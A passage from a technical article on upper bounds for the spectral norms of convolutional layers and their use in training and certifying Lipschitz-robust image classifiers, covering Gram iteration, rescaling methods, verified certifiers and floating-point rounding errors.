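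The factor comes from a theorem on trigonometric polynomials, which are finite sums of waves. Pfister and Bresler (2018), in *Bounding Multivariate Trigonometric Polynomials with Applications to Filter Bank Design*, considered such a polynomial of degree d in each variable, sampled at n equally spaced points per variable. In two variables, its largest absolute value is at most 1/(1 − α) times the largest sample, where

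α = 2d/n and n ≥ 2d + 1.

After N squarings, the squared Frobenius norm of the frequency matrix is a trigonometric polynomial of degree 2^(N+1)⌊k/2⌋. This gives α = 2^(N+2)⌊k/2⌋/n, and the Gram bound must be multiplied by (1 − α)^(−1/2^(N+1)).

Delattre and colleagues print half this value of α, even though they quote the theorem with the correct 2d/n. Their condition on the grid is too weak by about the same factor. The nine-weight filter above shows that the printed formula can fail. With no squarings and a 3 × 3 grid, the formula gives α = 2/3 and a correction of √3. The largest sample is 4, so the supposed bound is 6.93, but the filter's circular norm is 9 on any grid with an even number of points per side. The correct condition requires at least five points per side. Delattre's 2025 thesis repeats the mistaken formula and also applies it to zero-padded layers on larger images, where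 this filter's norm also approaches 9.

The numerical effect is smaller at practical sizes. For a 3 × 3 filter, five squarings and a 140 × 140 grid, the printed factor is 1.010 and the correct one is 1.039. The thesis plots the factor on an axis that runs to 1.07, while the printed formula stays near 1.01 for the grids shown, so the code behind the plot may well be correct. But a 3 per cent shortfall in each layer is enough to invalidate a certificate if the rest of the bound has no slack.

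The correct condition is also restrictive. Six squarings of a 3 × 3 filter would need a grid of at least 257 × 257, because every squaring doubles the degree. Applying the theorem before the squarings avoids this. For fixed unit vectors a and b, a*D(u, v)b is a trigonometric polynomial of degree ⌊k/2⌋, and the spectral norm of D(u, v) is its largest absolute value over all such a and b. The correction is then 1/(1 − 2⌊k/2⌋/n) for any number of squarings, which is 1.037 for a 3 × 3 filter on a 56 × 56 grid.

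An older result by Ehlich and Zeller, which Pfister and Bresler cite, gives a smaller correction factor on grids with an even number of points. Applying it once in each direction gives a factor of 1/cos²(π⌊k/2⌋/n), or 1.003 in the same case. On a 32 × 32 grid the factor is 1.010, so about a thousand frequency matrices can replace the 50,176 of the large image while loosening the bound by 1 per cent. For a zero-padded layer at a known image size, the slightly enlarged grid is simpler and needs no correction.

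A strided layer moves the window by more than one pixel at a time, so it computes only some of the outputs of the same layer with stride 1. Its norm is therefore no larger, and any upper bound for stride 1 remains valid, although it can be loose. If the stride equals the filter size, the windows do not overlap. According to the thesis, the layer's norm then equals the norm of the filter written as a single matrix, and ordinary Gram iteration applies.

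### Comparison with other bounds

The main alternatives either lack the guarantee or are less accurate. Ryu and colleagues adapted power iteration to zero-padded convolutions, which takes little memory but gives only a lower bound. Singla and Feizi rearranged the filter weights into four different matrices, took the smallest of the four spectral norms, and multiplied it by k. Araujo and colleagues derived a fast bound from Toeplitz matrix theory. It is exact for filters with a single input or output channel but can be loose for others.

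Delattre and colleagues compared several methods on random 3 × 3 filters with up to 32 channels and 32 × 32 inputs, where they could still compute the exact zero-padded norm. Power iteration was below the true value after 100 rounds. Six steps of iteration on the kernel gave the most accurate result. They also tested the corrected circular bound with six steps. Even their own condition would require a grid of at least 129 × 129 for that many steps, and they do not explain how they applied the factor.

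Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, proposed a bound that does not depend on image size. They treat the filter as a four-dimensional array, or tensor, with two axes for channels and two for positions. The frequency matrix results from combining the position axes with two waves, each a vector of length √k. Allowing arbitrary vectors of that length in place of the waves can only increase the maximum. This gives

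‖K‖_σ ≤ σ₁ ≤ k‖K‖_σ,

where ‖K‖_σ is the tensor's spectral norm, the largest value obtained by combining it with four complex unit vectors. The upper bound holds for circular and zero padding and is never worse than Singla and Feizi's. It can be at most k times too large.

Grishina and colleagues tested both bounds on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These are some of the layers:

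| Filter (outputs × inputs × size) | Exact norm | Singla and Feizi | Tensor bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3 × 7 × 7, stride 2 | 8.20 | 28.89 | 14.91 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 5.99 | 9.33 | 8.56 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 5.30 | 6.30 | 5.36 |
| 128 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 4.38 | 6.78 | 5.46 |
| 256 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 7.53 | 9.17 | 8.25 |
| 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 | 16.26 | 18.37 | 17.95 |

These errors multiply with depth. Over all 20 convolutional layers that they list, the product of the tensor bounds is about 15 times the product of the exact norms, and the product of Singla and Feizi's bounds is about 940 times as large as that of the exact norms. ResNet18 adds the outputs of parallel branches, so these products are only a rough guide to the effect on a bound for the whole network. For comparison, six squarings give a bound at most 5 per cent above the norm of a frequency matrix with 512 channels.

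Another weakness of the tensor bound for certification is that the computed value of ‖K‖_σ can be too low. Grishina and colleagues compute it with a version of power iteration that updates the four vectors in turn. The iteration approaches ‖K‖_σ from below and can stop at a local maximum, so they recommend several restarts. If it stops too early, k times the result may not be an upper bound. The margin for error is sometimes small. For a random 3 × 3 filter with 256 channels, the tensor bound was only 0.8 per cent above their reference value.

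Its advantage is that it needs less computation. One round takes a number of operations proportional to the number of filter weights, which is 36,864 in the ResNet18 example, while one round of squarings takes over 800 million complex multiplications. During training, it can also start from the vectors found in the previous step, whereas Gram iteration has to start afresh.

When Grishina and colleagues used the bounds to regularise ResNet18 on small images, the tensor bound increased training time by about 2 per cent, and Gram iteration ran out of memory. The memory failure is hard to reconcile with the 4.3 gigabytes that Delattre and colleagues measured for the same architecture on much larger images. One possible reason is that Grishina's group used automatic differentiation instead of the explicit gradient.

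## Training and certifying networks with the bound

During training, an optimiser can use a bound on each layer's spectral norm to keep the norms small. After training, the bounds supply the Lipschitz constant in the margin certificate. An inexact value does little harm in training, but a certificate is a proof only if neither the algorithm nor rounding has pushed the value below the true norm.

### Penalising large norms

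In 2023, Delattre and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss of a convolutional network. With b_j the Gram bound for layer j and L a target norm, the loss becomes

classification loss + μ × (sum of b_j over all convolutional layers with b_j > L).

The penalty pushes down only the layer norms that are above the target. The experiments used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with L = 1, μ = 0.1, six squarings and 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs.

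| Method of control | Test accuracy (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.32 ± 0.12 | 11.4 |
| Weight decay | 93.30 ± 0.19 | 11.4 |
| Gram iteration | 93.48 ± 0.08 | 31.9 |
| Singla and Feizi | 93.29 ± 0.15 | 38.4 |
| Araujo and colleagues | 90.66 ± 0.26 | 37.4 |
| Power iteration (Ryu and colleagues) | 93.27 ± 0.13 | 95.0 |
| Full decomposition (Sedghi and colleagues) | not finished | 6,750 |

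Gram iteration improved accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points, though the gain is probably real, given ten runs. Its effect on the norms is clearer. With Gram iteration, the layers' norms ended training at the target of 1, while Singla and Feizi's method left some as high as 1.1. The bound by Araujo and colleagues overestimates many norms, so the penalty pushed some of them far below the target, which may explain the lower accuracy with that bound.

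On ImageNet, ResNet18 reached 70.77 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch with the penalty, and 70.50 per cent when an already trained network was trained with it for ten more epochs. The baseline reached 69.76 per cent, but the paper gives no spread for it, so the difference may partly reflect other details of training. The penalty lengthened an epoch by only 5 per cent, from 746 to 782 seconds, which is surprising because it nearly tripled the time on CIFAR-10. Larger batches or a coarser frequency grid might explain the smaller overhead. Larger images alone cannot, because convolutions and squarings both take longer as the number of grid positions grows.

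These runs measured accuracy and control of the norms, not certified robustness. Even with every convolution at norm 1, the certificates for ResNet18 would be weak. Each of the network's eight residual blocks sums the outputs of two branches, which doubles the bound, so it reaches 2⁸ = 256. The batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, contribute further factors that the penalty does not control.

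### Rescaling a layer to norm at most 1

A layer can also satisfy the constraint by construction. Spectral normalisation divides all the weights by the spectral norm, so the largest singular value becomes 1. Small singular values remain small relative to it, which weakens the gradients passing back through the layer. Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal (AOL) rescaling instead divides each input channel by a separate number.

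To derive it, let A = WᵀW for a weight matrix W, and let D be the diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of A. In every row of D − A, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the others. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so xᵀAx ≤ xᵀDx for every vector x. Setting x = D^(−1/2) y turns this into

‖W D^(−1/2) y‖² ≤ ‖y‖².

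The rescaled matrix W D^(−1/2) therefore has spectral norm at most 1.

The spectral rescaling that Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2024 applies the same argument after N squarings. Let D_N contain the row sums of absolute values of (WᵀW)^(2^(N−1)). Taking square roots preserves the ordering between symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, so N − 1 square roots lead back to WᵀW on one side and a root of D_N on the other. It follows that

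W D_N^(−1/2^N) has spectral norm at most 1.

One squaring gives the AOL rescaling. (The last line of the published proof squares the diagonal matrix where it should take a root, but the rescaling is correct.)

As N grows, the direction v₁ that W stretches most dominates the row sums. The divisor of each channel with a nonzero entry in v₁ tends to σ₁, so the method approaches spectral normalisation on these channels. If a channel's entry in v₁ is zero, its divisor need not tend to σ₁. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2 has divisors 3 and 2 at every N, and dividing by them gives the identity matrix.

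Two small matrices show the effect of N. For the earlier matrix with rows (2.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 2.2), the row sums in WᵀW are 10 and 7, so AOL divides the channels by √10 and √7. The singular values become 1 and 0.72, compared with 1 and 0.67 under spectral normalisation, so AOL is the better choice for this matrix. But AOL can shrink a layer too much, because it sums absolute values and so ignores cancellation. The circular matrix of the kernel (−1, 1, −1) on three pixels has norm 2, but the absolute values in each row of WᵀW sum to 5. AOL therefore divides the matrix by √5, which leaves a norm of 0.894. A plain stack of 20 such layers could shrink differences between inputs, and therefore the margins, to about a tenth of their size. Two squarings give a norm of 0.934 and three give 0.965. The gap to 1 roughly halves at each step, which is slower than the quadratic convergence claimed in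 the theorem.

The experiments used the rescaling inside a residual layer called SLL, which Araujo and colleagues had introduced with AOL:

f(x) = x − 2WR²φ(Wᵀx + b),

where R is the diagonal rescaling and φ is the activation function. For two inputs that differ by Δx, let Δφ be the difference between the outputs of φ. Then

‖Δf‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4 ΔφᵀR²WᵀΔx + 4‖WR²Δφ‖².

For ReLU, each entry of Δφ is either zero or has the same sign as the matching entry of WᵀΔx, and it is no larger in magnitude. The middle term therefore subtracts at least 4‖RΔφ‖². The last term adds at most 4‖RΔφ‖² because WR has norm at most 1, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. Delattre and colleagues state the result for any 1-Lipschitz activation, but the argument also requires φ to be non-decreasing, which is true of their examples.

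The trained networks were a small one with 20 convolutional and 7 dense layers and a medium one with 30 convolutional and 10 dense layers. The rescaling used three steps of the kernel iteration for zero padding. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs and includes certified accuracy at four radii.

| Data and network | Rescaling | Accuracy | 0.141 | 0.283 | 0.423 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
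| CIFAR-10, small | AOL | 71.06 | 62.78 | 53.67 | 45.37 | 19.18 |
| | Spectral | 72.44 | 63.49 | 54.66 | 46.01 | 19.62 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | AOL | 72.41 | 63.72 | 54.48 | 46.38 | 19.92 |
| | Spectral | 73.38 | 64.64 | 55.43 | 46.79 | 20.18 |
| CIFAR-100, small | AOL | 46.05 | 35.13 | 26.72 | 20.49 | 7.3 |
| | Spectral | 46.62 | 35.46 | 27.42 | 21.14 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100, medium | AOL | 46.50 | 35.81 | 27.39 | 21.21 | 7.78 |
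| | Spectral | 47.50 | 36.50 | 28.54 | 21.89 | 8.13 |

The published table lists 0.073 and 0.075 for the small CIFAR-100 network at radius 1, directly above 7.78 and 8.13. The first two are almost certainly fractions, so the table here converts them to percentages. Spectral rescaling improves every figure, but certified accuracy rises by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the improvement is about as large as that from replacing the small network with the medium one under AOL. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

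### How the most accurate certified networks control their norms

Later networks have much higher certified accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compared their own architecture with earlier ones. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at radius 36/255, or about 0.141:

| Network | Control of the norms | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLL, largest version | AOL rescaling | 73.3 | 64.8 |
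| LiResNet | penalty using power iteration | 81.0 | 69.8 |
| BRONet (2025) | orthogonal by formula | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | orthogonal by optimiser | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| LipNeXt, larger, with synthetic training images | orthogonal by optimiser | 92.7 | 81.7 |

BRONet builds its weights from unconstrained matrices V using the formula I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which it applies separately at each spatial frequency. Brau and colleagues explain that this formula describes a reflection, which preserves all lengths. LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Each of its layers mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels by one pixel and undoes the mixing, then applies a second orthogonal matrix and a simple nonlinearity. The optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. To save time, it computes this factor only approximately,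 so once per epoch it replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

Neither design needs Gram iteration, because an orthogonal matrix has spectral norm 1. To allow for small deviations from orthogonality, a certifier could use the simpler bound σ₁² ≤ 1 + ‖WᵀW − I‖_F. Gram iteration is more useful for networks like LiResNet, whose certificates depend on estimates of norms that are not known in advance.

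The method of norm control accounts for only a small part of the differences in the table. Hu and colleagues also list seven earlier methods in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with synthetic images. Their certified accuracies at the same radius range only from 76.4 to 78.3 per cent, with SLL at 76.8. Architecture, training and extra data probably matter more. The ranking also depends on the radius. At 108/255, or about 0.423, the two LipNeXt models without synthetic images reach 45.9 and 43.3 per cent, below the 46.8 per cent of the medium network with spectral rescaling. An older AOL network reaches 49.0 per cent.

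Certified accuracy is much lower on ImageNet. A LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reaches 41.2 per cent at radius 36/255, and another, trained for larger perturbations, reaches 22.4 per cent at radius 1.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

All these figures assume that the certification software is correct. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published in 2021. To avoid division by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length of each vector before dividing by it, which caused the normalisation bug mentioned earlier. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, this gave a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low. With even smaller weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the program certified every prediction at every radius. It also certified inputs whose two highest scores were equal, although these lie on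 the decision boundary.

Better code could fix these faults, but power iteration would still give only a lower bound, so Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration. Their Dafny program computes with exact fractions, which would grow at each squaring, so it truncates every entry to 16 decimal places and bounds the error this causes. One step works as follows:

1. Compute MᵀM and an upper bound r on its Frobenius norm.
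2. Divide MᵀM by r and truncate the result, which gives the next matrix M′.
3. Compute an upper bound e on the Frobenius norm of the part that truncation removed.

By the triangle inequality, ‖M‖² ≤ r(‖M′‖ + e), where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. After the last step, the program bounds the norm of the final matrix by its Frobenius norm s. To bound the norm of the original matrix, it then goes through the steps in reverse, replacing s with √(r(s + e)) at each one. The computed square roots must also not be too low, so the program uses Heron's method, which approaches a root from above.

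Dafny checks the norms, and it also checks the certificates against a mathematical definition of robustness. The proof assumes three textbook results as axioms: the two facts behind the Gram bound and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The certifier almost matched the unverified tool on three networks. The certified share in this table includes wrong predictions that are provably stable.

| Data | Radius | Certified share, unverified (%) | Certified share, verified (%) | Certified accuracy, verified (%) | Time for the norms |
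|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.76 | 95.74 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.70 | 83.65 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.42 | 46.12 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

On MNIST, attacks showed that at most 97.46 per cent of predictions were robust, so the certifier missed at most 1.72 percentage points. The program computes the norms once per network. Each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

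### Floating-point rounding

The Dafny proof treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, but deployed networks round after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, therefore distinguishes rounding in the certifier from rounding in the network. Exact fractions avoid rounding in the certifier but lead to the long running times described above. They don't solve the problem of rounding in the network.

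For the certifier, Murray runs Gram iteration in double precision and adds a bound on the rounding error to the truncation error at each step. Each entry of MᵀM is a sum of p products, where p is the number of rows of M. Rounding changes MᵀM by at most about p × 2⁻⁵³ × ‖M‖_F² in Frobenius norm, plus a tiny term for numbers near zero. Even for p = 3,072, p × 2⁻⁵³ is only 3.4 × 10⁻¹³. The program divides the rounding bound by r, adds the result to e and works back through the square roots as before. It also starts from MMᵀ when that is smaller than MᵀM, since both have the same spectral norm.

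Murray proved in Rocq, a proof assistant, that the value the algorithm returns is never below the true norm. The proof covers the algorithm but not the Python program that implements it, whereas Tobler and colleagues verified their code. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, though on a newer laptop. The norms agreed with the exact computation to within 3.5 parts in 10¹¹ per layer.

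To study rounding in the network, Murray looked for false certificates from the exact certifier. For the three ordinary networks, these appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found none at the standard radii.

An adversary who controls the weights can cause false certificates. Murray added 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But single-precision numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences before the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5 per cent) and 370 on CIFAR-10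 (7.9 per cent). The search may have missed other false certificates.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's check instead requires

computed gap > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap in exact arithmetic, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the input itself, and E₂ does so for every input within distance ε. The check also rules out overflow. It rejected every false certificate that the searches had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii for the manipulated networks. A second version runs the network in double precision as well, to measure how large the errors and activations really are. These are the certified accuracies of the ordinary networks:

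| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed (%) | Worst-case rounding (%) | With measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs have large norms compared with the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. A network with the same hidden layers trained on handwritten characters loses less than one point in the worst-case version. Both versions take at most 17 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

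Both certifiers handle only dense networks, whose certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than half that of the best LipNeXt model. Murray expects the theory to cover zero-padded convolutions too, if there are sound upper bounds on their spectral norms. The kernel iteration or a slightly enlarged circular grid could supply these bounds if the program also tracks rounding in the convolutions or the Fourier transform. Low precision is another obstacle. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and the check certified no inputs when Murray tested dense networks in a somewhat more precise 16-bit format.
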